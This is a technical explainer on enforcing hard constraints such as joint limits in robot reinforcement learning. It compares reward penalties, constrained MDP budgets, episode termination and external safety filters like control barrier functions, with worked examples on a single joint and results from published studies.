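# Building constraints into the policy in robot reinforcement learning

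## Robots, learned policies and three places to put a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. In robotics the controller is usually a neural network that reads joint positions, velocities and other sensor data and sends commands to the motors many times a second.

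The method now works on fast physical tasks. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reported that Sony's robot arm, Ace, learned table tennis this way. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, the robot has beaten elite university and professional players under official rules, and it takes 20.2 milliseconds to go from sensing to acting, compared with roughly 230 for an elite human player.

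The basic procedure does not include the robot's physical limits. Joints have end stops, motors have a maximum torque, and an arm should not run into the table. Learning by trial and error involves trying random actions, which can break these limits on a real robot. *Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021), by the developers of one constraint method, points out that such a violation often means a major system failure. The designer therefore has to add the limits and choose where to put them.

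### How a robot learns from reward

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The state s should contain everything about the present that helps to predict what happens next; for an arm that means at least the joint positions and velocities. The action a is what the controller sends out, for instance a torque or an acceleration for each joint. The robot then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and a reward r arrives. The quantity to maximize is the expected return, the sum

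G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, a reward that arrives a second from now keeps about 60% of its weight.

A policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution π(a | s). Usually the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and sampling from it provides the exploration that learning needs. After training, the robot may use the mean instead. Lee warns that acting on the mean is not generally equivalent to sampling, so the deployed behavior needs separate testing.

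A Gaussian is unbounded, so a draw z from it can exceed a motor's limits. The common remedy is to pass z through tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and scale the result to the motor's range. For accelerations of up to 10 rad/s² in either direction, the action is a = 10 tanh z. This handles limits that are the same in every state, but most of the difficulty lies with limits that change with the state.

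Learning means changing the network's weights, written θ, so that the expected return J(θ) increases. The policy gradient is the direction of steepest increase. It looks hard to compute, because θ affects the return only through a long chain of actions and physical consequences. But the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the physics' probabilities, the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the physics terms do not contain θ. They vanish on differentiation, which leaves

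∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An update along this gradient makes actions with good consequences more probable and needs no model of the robot. But the sampled returns used to estimate q are noisy, because two nearly identical starts can end very differently after one contact. Most methods therefore also train a critic, a second network that estimates future return. Subtracting the critic's estimate for the state from the return gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average in that state.

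Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, follows this route and limits the incentive for large changes at each update. In soft actor-critic (SAC), also common, the critic scores state–action pairs and the policy shifts toward actions with higher scores. PPO's update depends on the probability of the action taken, while SAC's depends on how the critic's score changes with the action. Anything a designer inserts between the network and the motors therefore affects learning as well as motion.

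### Limits on commands, on states and on averages

The published limits of a real arm show how varied constraints are. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives, for the seven-joint Research 3 arm, a maximum torque of 87 Nm on the first four joints and 12 Nm on the last three. Torque may change by no more than 1,000 Nm per second. Every joint has the same acceleration limit of 10 rad/s², but the top speed is 2.62 rad/s for the first four joints and between 4.18 and 5.26 rad/s for the last three, and the position range also varies by joint. A single violation of any limit that the manufacturer classes as a necessary condition aborts the motion.

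Limits on torque and torque rate apply to the command, so the controller can check them using the value it is about to send and, for the rate, the previous value. The limits often differ from joint to joint. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) attributes the differences in rate limits to motor inertia, power bandwidth and transmission stiffness.

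Limits on joint position and on distance to an obstacle are limits on the state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the typical form, a requirement that the distance to the nearest obstacle never fall below a safety margin. A command violates such a limit only through the motion it causes, so a designer who wants to restrict commands needs a model of how they affect motion. That model may have to include the low-level controller as well as the arm. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci and Bi (2026) limit contact force in tasks such as inserting a peg or threading a nut, and whether an action respects that limit depends on the momentary state of the controller that carries it out.

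Much of the research literature constrains something else, namely an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular assigns a cost c(s, a) to undesirable events and keeps the expected accumulated cost under a budget ξ:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ.

A learning problem of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Suppose the cost is 1 when a joint hits its stop, with no discounting, and the budget is 0.01 per episode. A policy that hits the stop once in every hundred episodes then satisfies the constraint. Requiring the expected cost to stay below a threshold at each separate step is tighter, but it still averages over runs. A joint chance constraint bounds the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. The strictest versions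 in the survey require

P[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 at every step t.

This last form is a hard constraint, a limit that must hold at every time step, not just on average. Whether a constraint should be hard depends on what happens when it is violated. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), a study of flight control, sorts its constraints by this test. Violating a hard constraint counts as physical failure and ends the episode, whereas the aircraft can recover from violating a soft one. An average may be the right measure for energy use or wear, but it is a poor fit for an end stop, because a single violation can damage the joint and good behavior in other episodes does not undo the damage.

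### The feasible action set

A controller can use a hard constraint once it is expressed as the set of actions allowed at the current moment. This is the feasible action set, which many papers call the safe action set. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) defines the learning problem in these terms. Each state s has a set of feasible actions within the full action space, and the task is to maximize expected return while choosing only from that set at every step.

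The dependence on the state is easiest to see on a single joint. Suppose the joint is d = 0.3 rad, about 17 degrees, from its end stop and moves toward the stop at speed v. The policy chooses an acceleration a between −10 and 10 rad/s², with negative values meaning braking, and the joint holds that acceleration for one control step of 0.02 s. Braking at the full 10 rad/s² from speed v takes a distance of v²/20. The joint can therefore stop in time only if

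v² ≤ 20d.

If this ever fails, no available command can prevent the impact, so an action counts as feasible only if the condition still holds when the step ends. After one step the speed and the remaining distance are

v′ = v + 0.02a and d′ = 0.3 − 0.02v − 0.0002a.

Putting these into v′² ≤ 20d′ and collecting terms gives one inequality in a:

0.0004a² + (0.04v + 0.004)a + v² + 0.4v − 6 ≤ 0.

The left side is an upward-opening parabola in a, so the accelerations that satisfy the constraint form a single interval. The feasible action set is the part of that interval inside the motor's range.

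At v = 1 rad/s the inequality is 0.0004a² + 0.044a − 4.6 ≤ 0. The left side is −4.12 at a = 10 and −5.0 at a = −10. Its graph is an upward-opening parabola, so it is also negative between those points, and every acceleration from −10 to 10 is feasible.

At v = 2.4 rad/s the joint is still within the braking condition, since 2.4² = 5.76 and 20 × 0.3 = 6. The inequality is now 0.0004a² + 0.1a + 0.72 ≤ 0, or, multiplied by 2,500,

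a² + 250a + 1800 ≤ 0.

Its roots are (−250 ± √55,300)/2, or −242.58 and −7.42. Within the motor's range, the allowed accelerations are therefore [−10, −7.42], which rules out even coasting (a = 0). If the joint coasted, it would end the step at 2.4 rad/s with 0.252 rad left, but it would need 0.288 rad to come to rest. Even with full braking from then on, it would hit the stop at about 0.85 rad/s.

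The change between these two speeds is abrupt:

| Speed toward the stop (rad/s) | Feasible accelerations (rad/s²) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | −10 to 10 |
| 2.0 | −10 to 10 |
| 2.2 | −10 to 3.00 |
| 2.3 | −10 to −2.21 |
| 2.4 | −10 to −7.42 |
| 2.449 | −10 only |

At speeds up to about 2.07 rad/s, the end stop does not restrict the choice of acceleration. At a speed less than 0.4 rad/s higher, only one acceleration is feasible. A policy that sampled accelerations uniformly from the motor's range would always choose a feasible one at 1 rad/s, but only about 13% of the time at 2.4 rad/s.

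These intervals assume that the joint delivers exactly the commanded acceleration, that the controller has exact values for position and speed, and that the acceleration can jump from one value to another between steps. Real arms need a larger safety margin. The speed limit that Franka Robotics applies near an end stop has the same square-root form as the braking condition, but for the first joint it uses a deceleration of only 6 rad/s² and subtracts a further 0.66 rad/s. At 0.3 rad from the stop, the limit is 1.24 rad/s, about half the limit for the idealized joint.

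An action can also be a target position and speed instead of an acceleration. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ace's policy chooses such a target for each of the arm's eight joints, to be reached 32 milliseconds later. The feasible set for one joint is then a polygon in the plane of position and speed. It is small compared with the joint's full range, because little can change in 32 milliseconds, and it moves and changes shape with every decision.

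### Where the limit can go

A designer can write a hard constraint into the reward, into a separate module behind the policy, or into the policy itself. Surveys classify these methods differently. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides them by whether safety enters while the robot plans, while the policy generates an action, or during execution. The middle category includes both reward shaping and constrained action generation. For hard constraints, it helps to separate these two because they require different things of the designer.

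The designer can put the constraint **in the reward** by subtracting a penalty whenever the robot breaks the limit. For the joint above, the penalty could be a fixed amount λ at each step where v² exceeds 20d. This requires a test for violations, which a simulator can easily run, and a value for λ in the same units as the task reward, so the designer must decide how many points of table tennis one hard stop is worth. It requires no model of how commands produce motion and no change to the learning algorithm. In a CMDP, the designer sets an allowed amount of violation instead of a penalty.

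**In a module after the policy.** The network outputs a raw (uncorrected) action, and a safety filter, also called a shield, checks that action and replaces it if it is unsafe. At 2.4 rad/s, the filter might replace a raw action of 0 with −7.42, the closest feasible value. The designer has to supply a rule for choosing the replacement and a way to compute the set of feasible actions, or at least to test whether an action is in it. Both must run within the control step. This can be quick. *TrueÆdapt* (2020), which moves out-of-range accelerations to the nearest allowed value, needed at most 0.9 milliseconds to compute the ranges for seven joints. The policy can come from elsewhere and may already be finished. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tests such a module on a seven-joint arm and a humanoid with 19 joints.

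To put the constraint **in the policy**, the designer changes what the network's output means, so that every possible output corresponds to a feasible action. In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020), the network outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, which gives a position along the feasible interval from the lowest acceleration to the highest. In the example, when the joint moves at 1 rad/s, outputs of −1, 0 and 1 mean accelerations of −10, 0 and 10. At 2.4 rad/s, they mean −10, −8.71 and −7.42.

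This option also needs the feasible set, in a more explicit form than a yes-or-no test, because the designer must define a rule that maps any network output to a point in the set, in any state the robot may reach. For one joint, the set is an interval and the rule is a line of arithmetic, but for several joints that share a constraint, the set can be a many-sided shape that nobody has written down. The rule must also suit the learning algorithm, which may need the probability of the resulting action or the action's derivative with respect to the network's output. Because the network learns with the rule in place, the model of the limits must exist before training begins. Such a model is available for many robots. According to Robohub, engineers often know a robot's kinematics and dynamics in advance and can write its joint limits and collision constraints as formulas.

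## Penalties and cost budgets

A penalty lowers the reward for violating a constraint but leaves every action available. The robot can still drive a joint into its end stop, and the learning algorithm has to learn from experience to avoid doing so. The same is true of a cost budget, except that the algorithm sets the size of the penalty itself.

### Three ways to make a violation expensive

Let c(s, a) be 1 when an action violates a limit and 0 otherwise. With a fixed penalty λ, the robot trains on the reward

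r(s, a) − λ c(s, a).

A penalty method maximizes J_r(π) − λ J_c(π), where J_r is the expected discounted task return of policy π and J_c is its expected discounted number of violations. The coefficient λ is the penalty per violation.

In a CMDP the designer chooses a budget ξ instead and requires J_c(π) ≤ ξ. The usual solution method forms the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − ξ)

and alternates between two updates. The policy update increases L for the current λ, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty, because the term λξ does not depend on the policy. The second update changes the price, now called a Lagrange multiplier:

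λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĵ_c − ξ)).

Here Ĵ_c is the cost measured in the latest batch of episodes and η is a step size. With a budget of 0.01, a measured cost of 0.05 and η = 100, the penalty weight rises by 4. If the cost drops below the budget, the weight falls.

A third option ends the episode. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), write the objective as

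E[ Σₜ ( Πₖ₌₀ᵗ γ(1 − δₖ) ) rₜ ],

where δₖ is the probability that step k ends the episode. In the strict version δₖ is 1 whenever the robot violates any limit, so it loses the reward of that step and of all later ones. Rewards must not be negative, or the robot could gain by ending the episode early. The designer no longer chooses λ, but a violation still has a price, namely the reward the robot gives up. If it earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, that is about 100.

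### Finding the right price

A hard constraint rules out an action whatever the action would earn, whereas a price rules it out only when the gain is too small. Suppose a fast swing adds 1 to the return of a table tennis robot, compared with a cautious swing, and drives a joint into its stop with probability 0.01. The expected effect of the fast swing on the penalized return is

1 − 0.01λ,

which is positive for every penalty below 100. At λ = 50, a policy that has learned its task perfectly will choose the fast swing and hit the stop about once in a hundred swings. If the probability is 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 1,000.

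The break-even penalty is the gain divided by the probability, and the designer knows neither before training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that suitable coefficients depend on the system's transition probabilities, which reinforcement learning assumes are unknown. *Position* (2025), a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, argues that a coefficient has no meaning on its own because it weighs quantities with different units against each other. With several constraints, the designer has to choose all the coefficients jointly.

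The obvious reply is to make the penalty very large. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller both safe and optimal for the constrained task, and that any larger penalty does too. The joint from the previous section shows why a finite penalty can be enough. Once the joint breaks the braking condition, v² ≤ 20d, at speed v, it reaches the end stop within v/10 seconds whatever it does, which is at most 14 control steps at a top speed of 2.62 rad/s. If the task reward is between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the total future return is at most 100, and the penalty λ is multiplied by at least 0.99¹⁴, or 0.869. A policy that breaks the condition can therefore collect at most 100 − 0.869λ, while one that brakes in time collects at least 0. Any penalty above about 115 makes braking the better choice.

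This argument requires deterministic dynamics, which Massiani and colleagues assume. In the swing example, the robot receives the penalty only once in a hundred times, and if the probability of damage is small enough, even a penalty of 1,000 is too low. The theorem also requires that the robot start where failure is avoidable and that failure be final. It applies to the optimal controller, not to the policies that a learning algorithm tries before finding it. Massiani and colleagues add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

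Similar results exist for CMDPs. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes only the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. The penalized and constrained problems then have the same solution if the penalty factor is at least the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) proves a related theorem under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy keep the cost strictly below the budget. The theorem does not apply to a hard constraint, where the budget is zero, because a count of violations cannot fall below zero and so no policy meets Slater's condition.

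Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can also lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Sun and colleagues tested P3O, an algorithm built on an exact penalty of this kind, on a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards. P3O kept the average cost under the budget but earned a reward of −0.10, while a Lagrangian method that also met the budget earned 12.15. Sun and colleagues attribute P3O's results to the difficulty of tuning the penalty. Their own algorithm, FCPO, combines an exact penalty with a limit on the size of each policy update, and its results hardly changed when they varied the penalty factor from 5 to 40. So sensitivity to the penalty factor depends partly on the rest of the algorithm.

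Some requirements on averages cannot be enforced by any fixed penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Suppose the reward is 1 per step at the base and a fixed weight w per step in either region. If w is below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If w is above 1, it stays in one region forever. If w is exactly 1, every policy gets the same reward, including those that ignore a region. If the regions have different weights, the robot neglects the one with the lower weight. The solution is to choose at random between the two available moves in each place, but no choice of weights makes that the only optimal policy. A joint limit does not require such random choices, so the example supports CMDPs over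 fixed penalties but does not contradict the result of Massiani and colleagues.

### What an average lets through

A budget avoids having to guess how large each penalty should be, but it limits only the average cost. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) likewise accept such a limit only for costs such as wear or battery use. Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, gave the field a common benchmark for methods that use cost budgets. In its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, researchers commonly allow a cost of 25 per episode.

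A policy can keep its average cost below the budget of 25 and still have very bad episodes. In the evaluation by Sun and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm from 2017, met the budget on the PointCircle task with a mean cost of 15.02, but the standard deviation was 59.23. Because costs cannot be negative, at least one recorded cost must have been above 200, more than eight times the budget.

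One remedy is to constrain the probability that the robot stays within its limits for a whole episode, though this still allows a chosen rate of failure. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) derived a policy gradient for this constraint in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* and showed that it can offer a better trade-off between return and safety than a budget on accumulated cost.

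Another option is to set the budget to zero. If the expected number of violations is zero and no cost is negative, violations have probability zero, so in theory this is a hard constraint. But it causes problems for the algorithms. In the multiplier update above, Ĵ_c − ξ can no longer be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Kanwar and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because a low value leaves the policy unsafe and a high one keeps it overcautious. CPO, by contrast, looks for a better policy close to the current one that also meets the budget, and if there is none, it reduces cost without regard to reward. It tends to arrive at a policy that avoids hazards by doing very little, and it cannot leave that policy because any improvement on the task would temporarily raise the cost.

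Kanwar and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in their experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They compared it with eleven other methods at a cost budget of zero. The table shows the share of episodes without any violation, followed by the average reward, for four of the twelve methods. In Point Goal and Point Button, a simple robot moves among hazards to reach a place or press a button. In Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot must stay within a speed limit.

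| Method | Point Goal | Point Button | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68%, 2.4 | 47%, 1.9 | 100%, 860 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 47%, 2.8 | 18%, 3.2 | 58%, 890 |
| CPO | 86%, −1.5 | 76%, −3.2 | 100%, 880 |
| FOCOPS (a faster relative of CPO) | 34%, 6.5 | 15%, 9.9 | 100%, 970 |

On the speed limit, three of these methods reached 100% and still earned a high reward. Among hazards, the methods that violated the limits least had negative rewards, which means they barely attempted the task. On Point Button, none of the twelve methods exceeded 76%. These are end-of-training averages, so some of the violations may come from exploration noise rather than the policy's average action.

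### Violations during learning

On a physical robot, a hard constraint covers the steps taken during training as well. Exploration alone makes this difficult. Suppose a policy draws its actions from a Gaussian whose mean lies four standard deviations inside the limit. A single draw crosses the limit with probability 0.0000317. Over 1,000 independent draws, the probability of at least one violation is

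1 − (1 − 0.0000317)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.031,

or about 3%. At fifty decisions a second, 1,000 steps take twenty seconds. Over the 20 million steps that Kanwar and colleagues used for each training run, a policy that never came closer than this would violate the limit about 630 times.

Keeping the mean four standard deviations from the limit can also restrict exploration. When the joint in the earlier example approaches its stop at 2.4 rad/s, the feasible accelerations run from −10 to −7.42 rad/s². Even with the mean at full braking, the standard deviation can be at most 0.65 rad/s², about 3% of the motor's range. A penalty cannot entirely remove the risk of sampling an infeasible acceleration while the policy uses an unbounded Gaussian.

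Unless the designer makes the penalty begin before the limit, the robot has to violate the limit to learn the penalty, because a penalty it has never received doesn't affect its estimates. For this reason, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the Lagrangian method a "post-violation remedial approach" in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. Hazra and colleagues address this by adding a small incentive inside the allowed region that turns smoothly into a penalty at the boundary.

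Violations remain useful to the learner even late in training. Many algorithms learn to estimate how soon each state will lead to a violation. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) show that, under certain assumptions, the upper bound on this estimate's error grows as the policy becomes safer, because violations become rare and their timing more variable. The actual error may grow less. They therefore train a second policy to violate the constraint as often as possible while staying similar to the first. Once more than 95% of the sampled states count as feasible, the second policy collects half of the data. The method had the lowest violation rate in their benchmark tests, but using it on real hardware would mean deliberately damaging the robot.

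Training in simulation is the best answer to the concern that a robot may be damaged while it learns. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a policy for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, in 4,096 parallel simulations and then ran it on the real machine. Training took an hour for flat ground and ten hours for an obstacle course. With this approach, breaking a limit can damage the robot only after deployment, and the penalty or termination rule needs no explicit formula for the feasible action set. However, the simulator must resemble the robot closely enough for the policy to respect the limits on the real machine too.

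Their experiments also show how strict a learning signal can be before it stops working. With more than 60 constraints, ending the episode at every violation produced a reward of zero. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates something and so never receives any useful feedback. CaT therefore uses a graded termination probability,

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, eᵢ / mᵢ),

where eᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows. For a torque 0.5 Nm over the limit, with mᵢ = 2 Nm and pᵢ = 0.25, δ is about 0.06, and the robot loses 6% of the reward from that step onward. For collisions of the body and knees and for hard footfalls, pᵢ is 1. Chane-Sane and colleagues call these constraints hard, but a small excess still ends the episode only with a small probability. *SoloParkour* (2024),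 a later system for vision-guided locomotion, kept the same scheme.

In simulation on flat ground, CaT's policies exceeded the torque limit of 3 Nm on at least one joint 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a version of P3O. On the real robot, Solo-12, they completed 79% of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. The torque was again over the limit 0.5% of the time, which is an average of one control step every four seconds at the policy's rate of fifty decisions a second. Solo-12 evidently tolerated this, and CaT treats torque as a soft constraint, but the same rate would be unacceptable on an arm that aborts its motion at the first violation.

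The strongest practical evidence for putting limits in the learning objective comes from legged robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that earlier controllers trained without constraints had performed impressively. Their contribution is mainly to reduce tuning. By stating some requirements as constraints, they trained several different legged robots to cross difficult terrain while adjusting only one reward coefficient.

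### High-probability safety at every update

Some methods try to make policies safer during training as well as at the end. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) first computes an improved action distribution that is guaranteed to move toward the feasible set, then trains the network to imitate it. This helps early in training, when the policy has not yet learned where the limits are. The method guarantees only convergence, so early policies may still be unsafe.

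Robust safe gradient flow (RSGF-RL) aims at safety after each update. Its first version, by Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is meant to return a safe policy whenever the user stops it. Let C(θ) be the expected cost of the policy with weights θ, minus the budget, so that C ≤ 0 means the policy meets the constraint. An ordinary learning step would change the weights in the direction that most increases the return. RSGF-RL chooses the closest direction x that satisfies

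αC(θ) + ∇C(θ)·x + (β/2)‖x‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. If the cost is well under budget, C is clearly negative and the step may raise the cost a little. As C approaches zero that allowance disappears, and if C is positive the step has to reduce the cost. The last term on the left keeps the step short, because the gradient describes the cost accurately only near the current weights.

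The algorithm has to estimate C and its gradient from sampled episodes. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) extends the method to data collected by other policies and calculates how many episodes are enough for a safe policy to stay safe after the next update with a chosen probability.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with PPO and deploys the resulting policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. It proves that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability the constraint violation stays below a fixed bound throughout training. The bound is the bias in the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes.

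In this result, a policy is "safe" if its expected cost is within the budget, so a safe policy can still break a limit in some episodes. Mestres and colleagues set the budget so that at least 90% of episodes for the humanoid, and 95% for the drone, should pass without a violation.

The link between the budget and these percentages also weakens when later costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a violation in the last step of a ten-second, 500-step episode counts less than 1% as much as one in the first step. With these values, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that their experiments do not meet the theory's conditions on step size and number of episodes.

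The humanoid learned to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 m and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m, while PPO trained on the same task reward violated both limits. On squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed very similarly, and it beat CPO on both safety and performance. The real drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

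Mestres and colleagues found that plain PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as their own method on squatting when the penalty was weighted correctly. However, they found that the right weight depends strongly on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it in advance. On the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, though the researchers say more careful tuning might have helped. Their method also keeps some penalties. It constrains the humanoid's height, tilt and balance, but its joint limits remain as a penalty in the reward, with a weight of −10 for squatting and crawling and −0.5 for walking.

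## External safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors, so it can stop a violation that a penalty can only discourage. In state s, it turns the policy's raw action a into an executed action φ(s, a), and most filters leave safe actions unchanged. The filter works from the first step of training, when the policy's outputs are still close to random.

Filters differ in how they test an action and what they replace it with. Each kind can be worked through by hand for the joint from the first section, which is 0.3 rad from its end stop and has a motor range of −10 to 10 rad/s².

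### How a filter tests and replaces an action

The simplest design relies on a backup controller, such as full braking. The filter predicts the state the robot would reach after one control step of the raw action and checks whether the backup could still prevent a violation from there. If so, the robot executes the raw action; otherwise, it executes the backup's action. At 2.4 rad/s, coasting for one step would leave the joint too little room to brake, so the filter commands −10 rad/s². The backup works whenever the robot needs it because the filter checked that it would one step earlier. This holds only if the prediction is correct and the backup works from the robot's starting state.

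Few robots have a simple formula for their braking distance, so a predictive filter uses a model of the robot to simulate the raw action followed by the backup. It accepts the action if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, without violating a constraint on the way. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) also describes predictive filters that solve a trajectory optimization problem at each step. These filters can search for any safe continuation, so they may accept actions that a filter with a fixed backup would reject.

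A control barrier function (CBF) makes the correction start earlier. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter limits how fast h may shrink. The basic condition is

ḣ ≥ −λh,

where the dot means rate of change and λ is a positive constant. While h is large it may fall quickly, but it has to level off as it nears zero. For a speed limit v_max, h is v_max − v, and the condition becomes a ≤ λ(v_max − v).

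An end stop needs a second derivative, because acceleration changes the distance d only by way of the speed. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, a July 2026 paper whose filter is called Acc-CBF-QP, uses the condition

d̈ + λḋ + (λ²/4ζ²) d ≥ 0.

Since ḋ = −v and d̈ = −a, this is an upper limit on acceleration:

a ≤ (λ²/4ζ²) d − λv.

The constant ζ is at least 1, and larger values make the filter more conservative. With λ = 20 per second and ζ = 1, the joint must satisfy a ≤ 100d − 20v. At 0.3 rad from the stop, this becomes a ≤ 30 − 20v.

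The table shows what three filters do with a raw action of 0 (coasting) at this distance. One switches to full braking, one picks the closest feasible acceleration, and one applies the CBF limit.

| Speed toward the stop (rad/s) | Full braking as backup | Closest feasible value | CBF limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0 | no solution |
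| 2.3 | −10 | −2.21 | no solution |
| 2.4 | −10 | −7.42 | no solution |

The backup filter does nothing up to about 2.26 rad/s and then jumps to −10. Critics of filters complain about such abrupt corrections, and on a real arm the jump may break a limit on torque rate. The CBF filter starts to brake at 1.5 rad/s and brakes harder as the speed rises.

It has no solution in the last three rows because it requires more than 10 rad/s² of braking, even though the joint could still stop in time. A joint that runs under this filter from the start does not get into that situation. If it coasts toward the stop at 2.62 rad/s, the top speed of the Franka arm's first four joints, it begins to brake 0.52 rad away, passes the 0.3 rad mark at about 1.98 rad/s and never needs more than 9.6 rad/s². This assumes that the filter runs fast enough to treat time as continuous. The filter keeps the joint slower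 than necessary at the 0.3 rad mark, where the exact braking condition would allow 2.449 rad/s.

With several joints, many combinations of accelerations satisfy the limits, and the filter has to choose one. Acc-CBF-QP does this by solving a quadratic program, an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ‖M q̈ + D − τ_RL‖² over q̈, subject to A q̈ ≤ b.

Here q̈ is the vector of joint accelerations and τ_RL is the torque the policy outputs. M q̈ + D is the torque needed to produce those accelerations, where M is the robot's inertia matrix and D collects gravity, velocity-dependent forces and an estimate of outside forces. The rows of A and b hold the limits on torque, speed and position. They also constrain the distance between each pair of bodies that might collide, using a condition like the one for the end stop. The program finds the safe torque closest to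 τ_RL. A second version of the filter minimizes the change in acceleration instead of the change in torque.

Reachability analysis replaces the designer's choice of backup with the best backup possible. Let h(s) be the current margin to failure, such as the distance to the stop. The value

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest h that the robot ever reaches

is positive exactly when some policy can keep the robot clear of failure. For the joint, the best policy is full braking, so V = d − v²/20, which is 0.012 rad at 2.4 rad/s. Coasting for one step leads to a state with V = −0.036, so the filter rejects it. In general V satisfies

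V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the next state. According to Oh and colleagues, solving such an equation by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and an arm with seven joints already has fourteen. Researchers therefore train one network to approximate V and another to act as the backup.

### A CBF filter on two real robots

Many complaints about filters concern policies trained without one. Acc-CBF-QP is a good test of these complaints because its developers added it to finished policies. The first was a publicly available reaching policy for a Kinova Gen3 arm, trained without safety constraints. When the arm started from a pose other than its training pose, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the robot shut down. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits. When the arm moved between two ordinary targets 20 cm apart,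 with no limit in play, the filter changed the path by less than half a millimeter, if at all.

The other robot, a Unitree H1 humanoid, was harder because the mass in the manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's real mass, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. The walking policy was trained with CaT, the termination method from the previous section. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

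| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torque | Filter, closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

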